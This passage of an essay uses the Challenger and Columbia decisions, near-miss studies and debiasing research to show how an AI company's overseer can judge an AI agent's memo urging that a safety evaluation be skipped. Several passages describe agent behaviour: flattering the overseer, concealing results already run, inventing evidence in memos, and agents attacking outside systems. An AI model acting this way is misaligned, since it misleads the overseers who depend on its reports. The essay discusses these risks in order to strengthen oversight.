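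Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching, using sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

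Within a few hours, the same NASA managers heard a recommendation to wait and a recommendation to launch, both based on nearly the same data, which makes this case unusually close to the matched-argument test. They asked Thiokol to quantify the case for waiting, but asked only for a written copy of the case for launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, noticed the difference. He could see why NASA questioned a limit of 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

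The match isn't perfect. Mulloy believed the 40°F limit applied only to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. He also had two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. A contractor that withdraws its objection also gives its customer a reason to relax, even if the data haven't changed.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. That evening, the discussion of temperature centred on flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. An AI research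 agent could have made that comparison in seconds, so it might have helped the people arguing for delay more than anyone else.

### Having to prove the danger

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints held in the cold and no one could have proved that they would all fail.

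The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one manager launches only if at least 90% sure that the joints will hold, and another delays only if at least 90% sure that a joint will fail. If both put the chance of failure at 30%, the first delays and the second launches.

The Commission's formal finding of a reversed burden of proof concerned a different problem, the ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines lit. The Commission found that NASA seemed to want Rockwell to show that the launch was dangerous, rather than that it was safe, as was usual. It also found Rockwell's position ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident.

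The evidence of a reversal in the O-ring case comes from testimony given after seven people had died, when Lund had an obvious reason to stress the pressure from NASA. Hardy remembered the discussion as much like those before other flights, and Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Still, NASA managers apparently made the same demand of two contractors in little more than 12 hours, and the official who heard Rockwell's warning had not taken part in the argument with Thiokol. The demand therefore looks more like a habit of the organisation than a result of one manager's temperament.

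The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer, a pressure that auditors also face. It also found that senior officials heard little or nothing of the warning. At 5 a.m., Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. The launch director and the two most senior Shuttle officials never heard of it. An overseer who relied on an agent's summary could be just as badly informed if the agent described an engineer's objection only as "resolved".

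### Columbia and the missing photographs

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the Shuttle Columbia 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. When Columbia returned sixteen days after launch, hot air entered through a hole in the wing, and the crew of seven died.

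In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. It found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, whereas NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed photographs to prove that the wing was damaged, but managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for photographs. A team lead would put a safety team in the same position by demanding proof that an unfinished evaluation would find a problem.

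The Board's account of Challenger is less exact. *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of its report, repeats the Rogers Commission's words about making a contractor prove the danger without mentioning that they referred to ice. Readers could easily conclude that the Commission had made a formal finding about the O-rings. The Board's evidence about Columbia is therefore more useful than its quotation, since it came from a separate investigation of a separate decision.

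Schedule pressure was present before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the Shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. Managers were also trying to deliver a part called Node 2 to the International Space Station by a date that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered artificial. NASA had made many management reforms after Challenger, but the Board concluded that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected damage had all returned.

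The cost of the first accident shows how small a reduction in risk can justify a delay. A White House committee put the cost of recovering from Challenger at $12 billion. If a day's wait had cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of losing the Shuttle by one in 1,200, even without counting the lives of the crew. Mulloy's remark about April was about a permanent rule, which would have cost much more. NASA could have waited for a warmer day without settling that rule the same evening.

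### How damage became normal

In a book discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the rings had a safety margin, and accepted the damage. They compared later damage with what they had already accepted, so each flight seemed only slightly different from the last.

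The facts in the Rogers Commission's report fit much of this account. After an O-ring failure in 1985, Mulloy placed a constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's project staff did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly-tracking system held no reports of it. Even one of Boisjoly's charts from the evening before the launch included reasons for having kept flying. The Commission judged this history more harshly, concluding that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, then treated it as an acceptable risk.

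Vaughan's reading also explains some of the managers' behaviour. Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol, which would be strange if he had decided to gamble. When he consulted his advisers during the break, none of them disagreed with him. In her account, the managers applied NASA's usual standards for a technical argument, which required numbers. Boisjoly had seen that the soot from the cold launch was as black as coal, but he had no measurement that connected it to temperature.

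However, accepted practice doesn't fully explain why the managers demanded numbers for one recommendation and not for the other. The engineers who opposed the launch shared NASA's habits too, since they had accepted damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Vaughan does not deny that schedules mattered. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she warned that economic strain and schedule pressure persisted at the agency. She also blamed structural secrecy, her term for the way an organisation's layers keep information from the people who need it.

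Motivated reasoning could have contributed to the gradual change that Vaughan describes. Each time NASA decided that the latest damage was acceptable, that decision let it keep flying. It is impossible to tell from the record how much was due to hope and how much to precedent, because both favored flying at every step. But if Vaughan is right, the most important mistakes came well before the evening before the launch, and unbiased managers could have made the same decision using the standards they had inherited. Someone investigating a skipped AI evaluation would likewise learn more from the company's earlier exceptions than from the last memo.

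The history of foam strikes in the Columbia report seems to support Vaughan's theory. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a repair problem. NASA recorded this history before anyone applied the theory to it, which makes it better evidence than the report's chapter comparing the two accidents. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so its agreement with her earlier book is not independent support.

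### Lucky escapes that people count as successes

If Vaughan is right, people can see a damaged part come back from a flight and feel safer. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether they do. A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about equally well after a near miss and after a success, but differently after a failure. NASA staff therefore penalized the manager little or not at all for needing luck.

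In a second set of studies, people chose between safer and riskier options. In one experiment, they operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and were given estimates of the chance of wheel damage. Everyone read the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's electronic supplement. Students' payoffs depended on the task, so they had a reason to choose carefully. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

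Some of that could be sensible, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is smaller than it seemed. But Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If people had simply learned from the evidence, they should have lowered that estimate. The study therefore supports one step in Vaughan's account, though a classroom exercise about a rover is very different from a decision about a crew.

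A near miss can be evidence of greater danger. Suppose a joint is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A robust joint fails on 1% of flights and leaks soot without failing on 5%. A fragile joint fails on 20% and leaks soot without failing on 50%. After one flight in which the joint leaks soot but doesn't fail, an engineer who files the flight as a success and records only "no failure" should lower the chance that the joint is fragile from 50% to 45%. An engineer who also records the soot should raise it to 91%.

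Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people took fewer precautions after learning of earlier storms that had done no harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people become more cautious if they see the event as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if they see it as one that didn't happen. The same sooty O-ring could support either view, so whoever writes the report on it has considerable influence over the next decision.

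Safety specialists can also misread near misses. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American workplace health association AIHA, warns that they are prone to the gambler's fallacy of thinking that a run of near misses means an accident is overdue. It adds that telling a warning from a false alarm is surprisingly hard, even after an accident. An AI agent that cited every odd result as a sign of imminent disaster would deserve as much scepticism as one that cited every quiet month as proof of safety.

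### Decisions that nobody investigated

Presidents appoint commissions to study disasters, not successful launches. Engineers probably raised worries before many other Shuttle flights, and managers who overruled them mostly turned out to be right. Without those cases, nobody can tell from Challenger how often managers dismissed good warnings or gave in to bad ones.

A record of mostly correct decisions wouldn't show that a policy of overruling warnings was sound, though. Suppose managers overrule 50 warnings, each of which would have delayed a launch by one $10 million day, and are right 49 times. They save $500 million and then lose $12 billion in one accident. The policy is terrible, but someone who looked only at the 49 good outcomes would approve of it. Investigators who look only at an accident can make the opposite mistake and condemn such a policy even when the stakes were low enough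 to make it reasonable.

Hindsight also affects the testimony. When witnesses described the evening to the Rogers Commission, they already knew that the O-rings were under suspicion. That evening, McDonald had also cited ice on the pad and rough seas that threatened booster recovery as reasons not to launch. Marshall's director and the launch director both testified that they would have objected if they had known more. That may be true, but neither could easily have testified otherwise.

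The arguments in these cases also came from humans, who may behave differently from an AI agent. Boisjoly gave up when he saw that nobody was listening, and he accepted that managers had the right to decide. An AI agent could keep sending memos, and it has no customer to lose, though training on approval might give it something like a wish to please. At Thiokol, the people who knew the boosters best argued for waiting, whereas in the invented case the agent that prepared the training run argues for starting. An overseer who insisted on waiting would therefore have to resist the technical expert. Still, the inquiries show that managers need little persuasion to accept a welcome conclusion, since Thiokol's final case for launching was a handwritten note that a manager read over the telephone.

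### When officials fear saying yes

Drug regulators often have the opposite incentives. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and kept asking its American distributor for more evidence. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Kelsey became a national hero and received a medal from President Kennedy.

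Kelsey was right, but patients who die waiting for a good drug attract far less attention than the victims of a bad one. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs, but that he could not find one about its failure to approve a drug.

Under the threshold rule from decision theory, uneven blame could raise an honest official's standard for approving a drug. Suppose that wrongly approving a drug and wrongly refusing it would each cause 100 deaths. The official should approve the drug if it is more than 50% likely to be good. But if the public blames the official for all the deaths from a bad drug and only a tenth of those from delay, the official's own threshold rises to 91% (100/110). The official may never think about blame, and may sincerely believe that patient safety requires 91%.

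In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested at the FDA's headquarters, making the victims of delay visible, and the agency found ways to give dying patients faster access to new drugs. This doesn't prove the agency had been too cautious before. Someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment has less to lose from a bad drug, so a lower threshold could be right for that patient. But the protests made it harder for officials to refuse drugs, because until then they had heard mostly about harmful approvals.

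The direction of the bias therefore depends on which mistake people can see and whom they blame for it. In January 1986, a launch delay at NASA would have been obvious the next morning, while a disaster seemed unlikely after 24 flights without one. After the loss of Challenger showed that a disaster could happen, NASA waited 32 months to fly again. Schedule pressure returned over the next 87 flights.

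In an AI company, idle chips appear in that week's figures beside the team lead's name, while a danger that the evaluation would have caught might appear months later in another team's product. These incentives favour starting the run. They can change after a public incident, which may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their agents attacked outside systems. A company could predict which way its overseers will lean when there has been no recent incident by checking whom it last blamed for a needless delay and whom for a missed danger.

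## Remedies that fix the standard before the argument is heard

An overseer who knows they lean towards starting still has to work out how far to correct for it, and resolving to be fair helps them little. Most of the remedies below make people decide how they will judge the evidence before they know which conclusion it supports. If they work, the strength of evidence the team lead requires for starting and for waiting will differ only as much as the consequences justify.

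### Imagining the opposite result

Two of the psychologists who ran the death-penalty experiment later tested a simple remedy for the bias they had found. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, asked some people to consider whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced the bias more, both in this experiment and in a second one about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers also prompted people to consider the opposite without instructing them to, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

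The question about the opposite result may have worked better than the instruction to be unbiased because most people already think they are being fair, and the question gives them a specific comparison to make. People in experiments also sometimes do what they think the researcher wants, but this is a less likely explanation, because the instruction makes the researcher's wishes plainer and so should have worked at least as well as the question.

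A similar exercise has helped experts resist anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by a suggested number after listing arguments against it. A memo that puts the chance of the two evaluations disagreeing at "perhaps 2%" gives its reader such a number.

The team lead could ask whether four disagreements between evaluations would have persuaded them to wait nine more days. If not, they need a reason why four agreements should persuade them to start. This check depends on the team lead remembering to ask, and it relies on the same judgment that is in doubt. They may sincerely believe they would have accepted the other memo.

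Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether debiasing training works when nobody reminds people to use it. Business students in Paris played a detective video game that gave them feedback on their own biases. In a separate class, they worked through a case modelled on the Challenger launch. They ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures, and another showed races without failures. As with the data on Challenger's O-rings, the danger was clear only to someone who compared the failures with the successes.

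Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The benefit did not clearly fade over six or seven weeks. Training dates, rather than random assignment, determined who had played the game before the case, but the gap was at least as large among students who trained within three days of it. Most of the trained students still chose wrongly after more than an hour of practice, so a company would need more than training.

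### Judging the test before its result

Journals usually decide whether to publish a study after reading its results, which favours studies that found something. For a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

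Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives. But researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they think are less likely to succeed, so some of the 52-point gap could have nothing to do with bias.

An AI research agent could submit its comparison of the two evaluations in the same way. Before running it, the agent would state which models it will compare, what counts as agreement, and what result would justify skipping the full evaluation. The team lead could then object that four models are too few, or that all four are smaller than the new one, before learning whether they will like the result.

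The analogy weakens because a journal's reviewers seldom gain anything if a hypothesis succeeds, while the team lead gains nine days. The lead may approve a lenient plan because they can guess what it will allow. An agent could also run the comparison in a few minutes, see the result, and submit the plan as if it hadn't. To prevent this, the company would need a record of everything the agent had run, or a comparison that uses models nobody has evaluated yet.

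Physicists can hide results from the people analysing the data. Edge's *Blind Analysis* explains that researchers check a surprising measurement harder than one they predicted. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, report at least circumstantial evidence that this kind of bias affected past measurements. An overseer might similarly check an unwelcome memo harder than a welcome one.

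In one version of blind analysis in physics, a computer adds a secret number to the result. The physicists look for errors and settle on their method before removing the number. Because it hides the real result, they can't stop checking when the answer looks right. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other fields should adopt the practice.

A colleague could scramble the verdicts in the evaluation records before the team lead sees them. The team lead would decide whether the comparison was large and relevant enough to act on, and only then learn the real verdicts. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a paper on blinding in psychology, notes that blinding needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to design the analysis. The agent that wrote the memo would be a poor choice to hide the data.

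Blinding would have to start before an agent's memo asking to skip an evaluation arrives, because by then the agent has presumably found agreement. Blinding also works badly for some decisions. A physicist can keep a measurement hidden for months, but nobody should hide a transcript in which a model attacks another company's systems.

Harrison points out in *Blind Analysis* that the value of a measurement contains no information about whether it is correct. But an overseer often has background knowledge that makes some results more believable than others. The team lead who was 80% sure that a model was safe had good reason to trust a quick test less when it suggested otherwise. Blinding would still make them judge the test on its design and use their background knowledge only once, when deciding what to do. Without blinding, they might use it to discount the test and then again to discount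 the danger.

The physicist Robert Golub doubts that blinding is worth the trouble. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), he argues that even double-blind medical trials fail to prevent bias when experimenters are determined enough, and that good physics depends on character. His objection is strongest when the bias is deliberate. An overseer who has already decided to start will find a way around scrambled labels, but one who sincerely wants the right answer may welcome them.

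### When one plan is best for everything

Some memos claim that starting early is best for both the schedule and safety, perhaps because the new model will help the safety team. People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, call this pattern suspicious convergence. In their standard example, an opera lover argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. After learning that the listener cares only about human welfare, the opera lover concludes that it is the best way to improve welfare too.

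The claim is suspicious because the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another, even if the two purposes are related. Suppose the team lead has ten options, including starting a smaller run, lending the chips to another team, and spending the nine days on safety experiments. If an option's value for the schedule were unrelated to its value for safety, the same option would be best for both one time in ten. A positive relationship would raise that chance, but usually not close to certainty.

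If the only options were starting or waiting, the chance would be one in two, and the coincidence would be unremarkable. An overseer should therefore check whether a memo has left out the other eight options. A more modest claim also deserves less suspicion. "Starting early saves $4.3 million and adds a small risk" is easier to believe than a claim that starting early has no drawbacks.

Another warning sign is a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it are withdrawn. Suppose the team lead tells the agent that the four earlier models were smaller. If the agent drops the point about matching verdicts but finds a new reason to start, it may have reached its conclusion before it had either reason. None of this shows that the memo is wrong, since a biased argument can still be right. The same suspicion applies to a safety researcher who finds that delay is also best for profits,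 morale and hiring. In either case, the overseer can ask which option would be best if only safety mattered, and have someone investigate that question directly.

### Asking for the opposite memo

The team lead could also ask for a second memo that argues for waiting as strongly as possible. The lead could then consider the opposite by reading the case for it rather than imagining it. The second memo would resemble the materials in the 1984 experiments that made the opposite possibility more obvious. It would probably include the fact that the four earlier models were smaller, which the original memo omitted.

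How much the second memo helps depends on how well an agent can argue for something false. Suppose it can write a convincing memo for starting in 90% of cases where starting is right and 80% where it is wrong, and a convincing memo for waiting in 80% of cases where waiting is right and 30% where it is wrong. These invented figures have the following effect on a team lead who is initially 50% confident that starting is right, assuming the two memos succeed or fail independently given which choice is right.

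| What the team lead has read | Chance that starting is right |
|---|---|
| A convincing memo for starting | 53% |
| The same memo and a weak one for waiting | 80% |
| The same memo and a convincing one for waiting | 30% |

The memo for starting is almost worthless by itself because the agent could nearly always have written it. The memo for waiting is much more informative, because the agent often fails to make a convincing case when waiting is a mistake. If the agent could argue equally well for anything, neither memo would help, and the team lead would have to check the facts in both.

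A different copy of the agent should write the second memo, with the same data and the same amount of time, because an agent that has just argued for starting may argue weakly against it. In the tests of AI models, instructions about what to pursue changed some models' conclusions, which is useful when a company wants an advocate for each side. But an agent told to argue as strongly as it can may exaggerate or invent evidence, and two polished memos can make a one-sided question look balanced. The overseer may also be more suspicious of the second memo than they were of the first.

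### Committing to a rule in advance

A precommitment goes further than these checks because the overseer states in advance what they will do. Ebersole's *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* suggests that people who commit to an evaluation of new evidence before seeing the results may find it harder to reinterpret those results later.

In one of Ebersole's experiments, parents and people who expected to have children read about studies comparing day care with care at home. Some of them had to say which research method they considered more valid before they learned what each study had found. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, report that people who didn't have to judge the methods first rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs, and that this pattern disappeared among those who did.

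Tierney and colleagues also looked at people who believed that home care was better but used or planned to use day care, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. In an earlier, smaller experiment, such people had judged the studies according to their hopes. In this one, they judged the studies according to their beliefs. The commitment removed the influence of prior belief, but the experiment found no influence of hope that it could have removed. The same paper did not reproduce a finding that people shift their hiring criteria to favour men for stereotypically male jobs. Both results weaken the evidence that people change their standards to suit their wishes. A company could still benefit from fixing its standards early, because an overseer who believes too readily that evaluations find nothing will skip too many of them, whether or not the overseer hopes that belief is true.

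*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports a less encouraging result from senior executives, who resemble overseers more closely. In its experiments, they tended to stay committed to failing new products. Neither better information nor setting their own decision rules at launch greatly reduced this bias. The team lead's order to wait was a rule of this kind, and the lead dropped it after the first good memo. Someone with no stake in the run might write a stricter rule and be slower to waive it.

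It is better for overseers to commit to a standard, such as how many matching verdicts would be enough, than to an opinion. *In error* (Lewis, 2017), a digest of research, describes an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann in which people wrote down a first estimate before receiving more information. This made their final beliefs less accurate, apparently because they wanted to be consistent. A team lead who announces that the model is safe may then defend that opinion. The auditors who became more compliant after assessing the quality of a client's methods already knew which method the client preferred, so it also matters that the standard is set before the argument is heard.

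Suppose the rule is that the shorter evaluation can replace the full one only if the evidence rules out a disagreement rate of 10% or more at the 95% confidence level. If the comparisons are independent, that takes 29 agreements in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Four in a row rule out only disagreement rates above 53%. A company won't have 29 comparable frontier models, but it could plant known faults in copies of smaller ones and run both evaluations on those. Anyone who had done this calculation before the memo arrived would have known that four agreements were far too few.

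The rule should also state in advance how much harm is at stake. Otherwise the team lead could commit to a set number of verdicts and later decide that the danger was too small for the rule to apply.

### When the rule is wrong

A fixed rule can be wrong from the start or become outdated. The team lead's evaluation may have taken one day when somebody first required it, or newer models may recognise it as a test, in which case waiting nine days would give false reassurance. An overseer who followed the rule anyway would be ignoring good evidence, which the rule was meant to prevent. A simple waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, leaves less to interpret than a rule about evidence, but may be far too long for one model and too short for another.

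Psychologists met the same problem when they began publishing their study plans in advance (preregistration). Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, accept that following a plan is not always feasible or even desirable, but want researchers to disclose departures from it. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that more than half of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and about a fifth changed the direction of a prediction. A written rule may therefore do little if nobody compares it with the eventual decision.

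The best reply to the objection is to allow revisions but also set a standard for them in advance. The company could require that someone with no stake in the current run approve any change, and that the change apply only from the next run. If the rule is wrong, this costs the company one more needless delay, or about $4.3 million in the invented case, but it prevents anyone from rewriting the rule to win the current argument. Regular reviews would also let the company update its rules when no run depends on the outcome.

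If engineers discover a new kind of danger during an evaluation, the company should be able to add a test immediately. But if stricter rules always take effect at once and looser ones never do, a cautious employee could extend every evaluation indefinitely. Any emergency change should therefore expire after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer renews it.

An internal standard for revising commitments cannot bind a company's leaders if they can also change the standard. Anthropic openly revised its policy to drop its promise to stop training. The largest commitments therefore need an outside party that can refuse a change or at least publicise it.

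### Logging the arguments and the decisions

A company could find out whether it needs these remedies by logging every counterargument its agents make. Each entry would record whether it argued for speed or caution, how an independent reviewer rated its quality, how bad each kind of mistake would be, what the overseer decided, and what happened later.

In the earlier example with 100 proposals in each direction, the overseer accepted 50% of those for speed and 19% of those for caution. The number of cases that a company needs in each direction to detect a difference between two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, is about

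n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of the two rates. For 50% and 19%, n is 36. With that many cases, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there was none. A busy team might collect 72 memos in a few months. A gap between 50% and 40% would take nearly 400 in each direction.

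Different acceptance rates alone don't establish bias. Suppose an overseer applies the same threshold to memos for speed and memos for caution, accepting 69% of the sound ones and 31% of the unsound ones in each group. If 80% of the memos for speed are sound but only 20% of those for caution are, the overseer will accept 61% of the memos for speed and 39% of those for caution without favouring either side.

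Equal rates can also hide a bias. The overseer in the earlier example accepted 31% of unsound proposals for speed and 31% of sound proposals for caution. If every proposal for speed had been unsound and every proposal for caution sound, the two acceptance rates in the log would have been identical.

The company therefore has to compare memos of similar quality, about similar delays and dangers. Reviewers should rate each memo before its outcome is known and without seeing the overseer's decision, because a memo looks wiser after it turns out to be right. It's hard to rate a memo without seeing what it recommends, but a colleague could give reviewers just the evidence. Some reviewers should come from outside the company, since employees may share the overseer's belief that evaluations rarely find anything.

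Outcomes are hardest to record for the decisions that matter most. Everyone learns what the evaluation found if the team lead waits for it, but if they start the run early and cancel the evaluation, the log may never show whether it would have found a fault. The company could fix this by finishing the full evaluation for a random share of the runs that started without it.

A log can also distort the decisions it records. If managers judge overseers by their acceptance rates, an overseer can even out the figures by accepting a dozen requests for a delay of a few hours and refusing the one request for a delay of nine days. Recording the length of each delay would expose this.

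An agent that has learned to please its overseer may also write few memos urging caution. If it wrote nine memos urging speed for every one urging caution, the company would need about 200 memos in total, instead of 72, to detect the same difference. Matched requests would produce a memo for waiting whenever an agent argued for starting. Since the overseer can act on only one memo in each pair, the company would have to compare how strong the overseer judged each memo to be.
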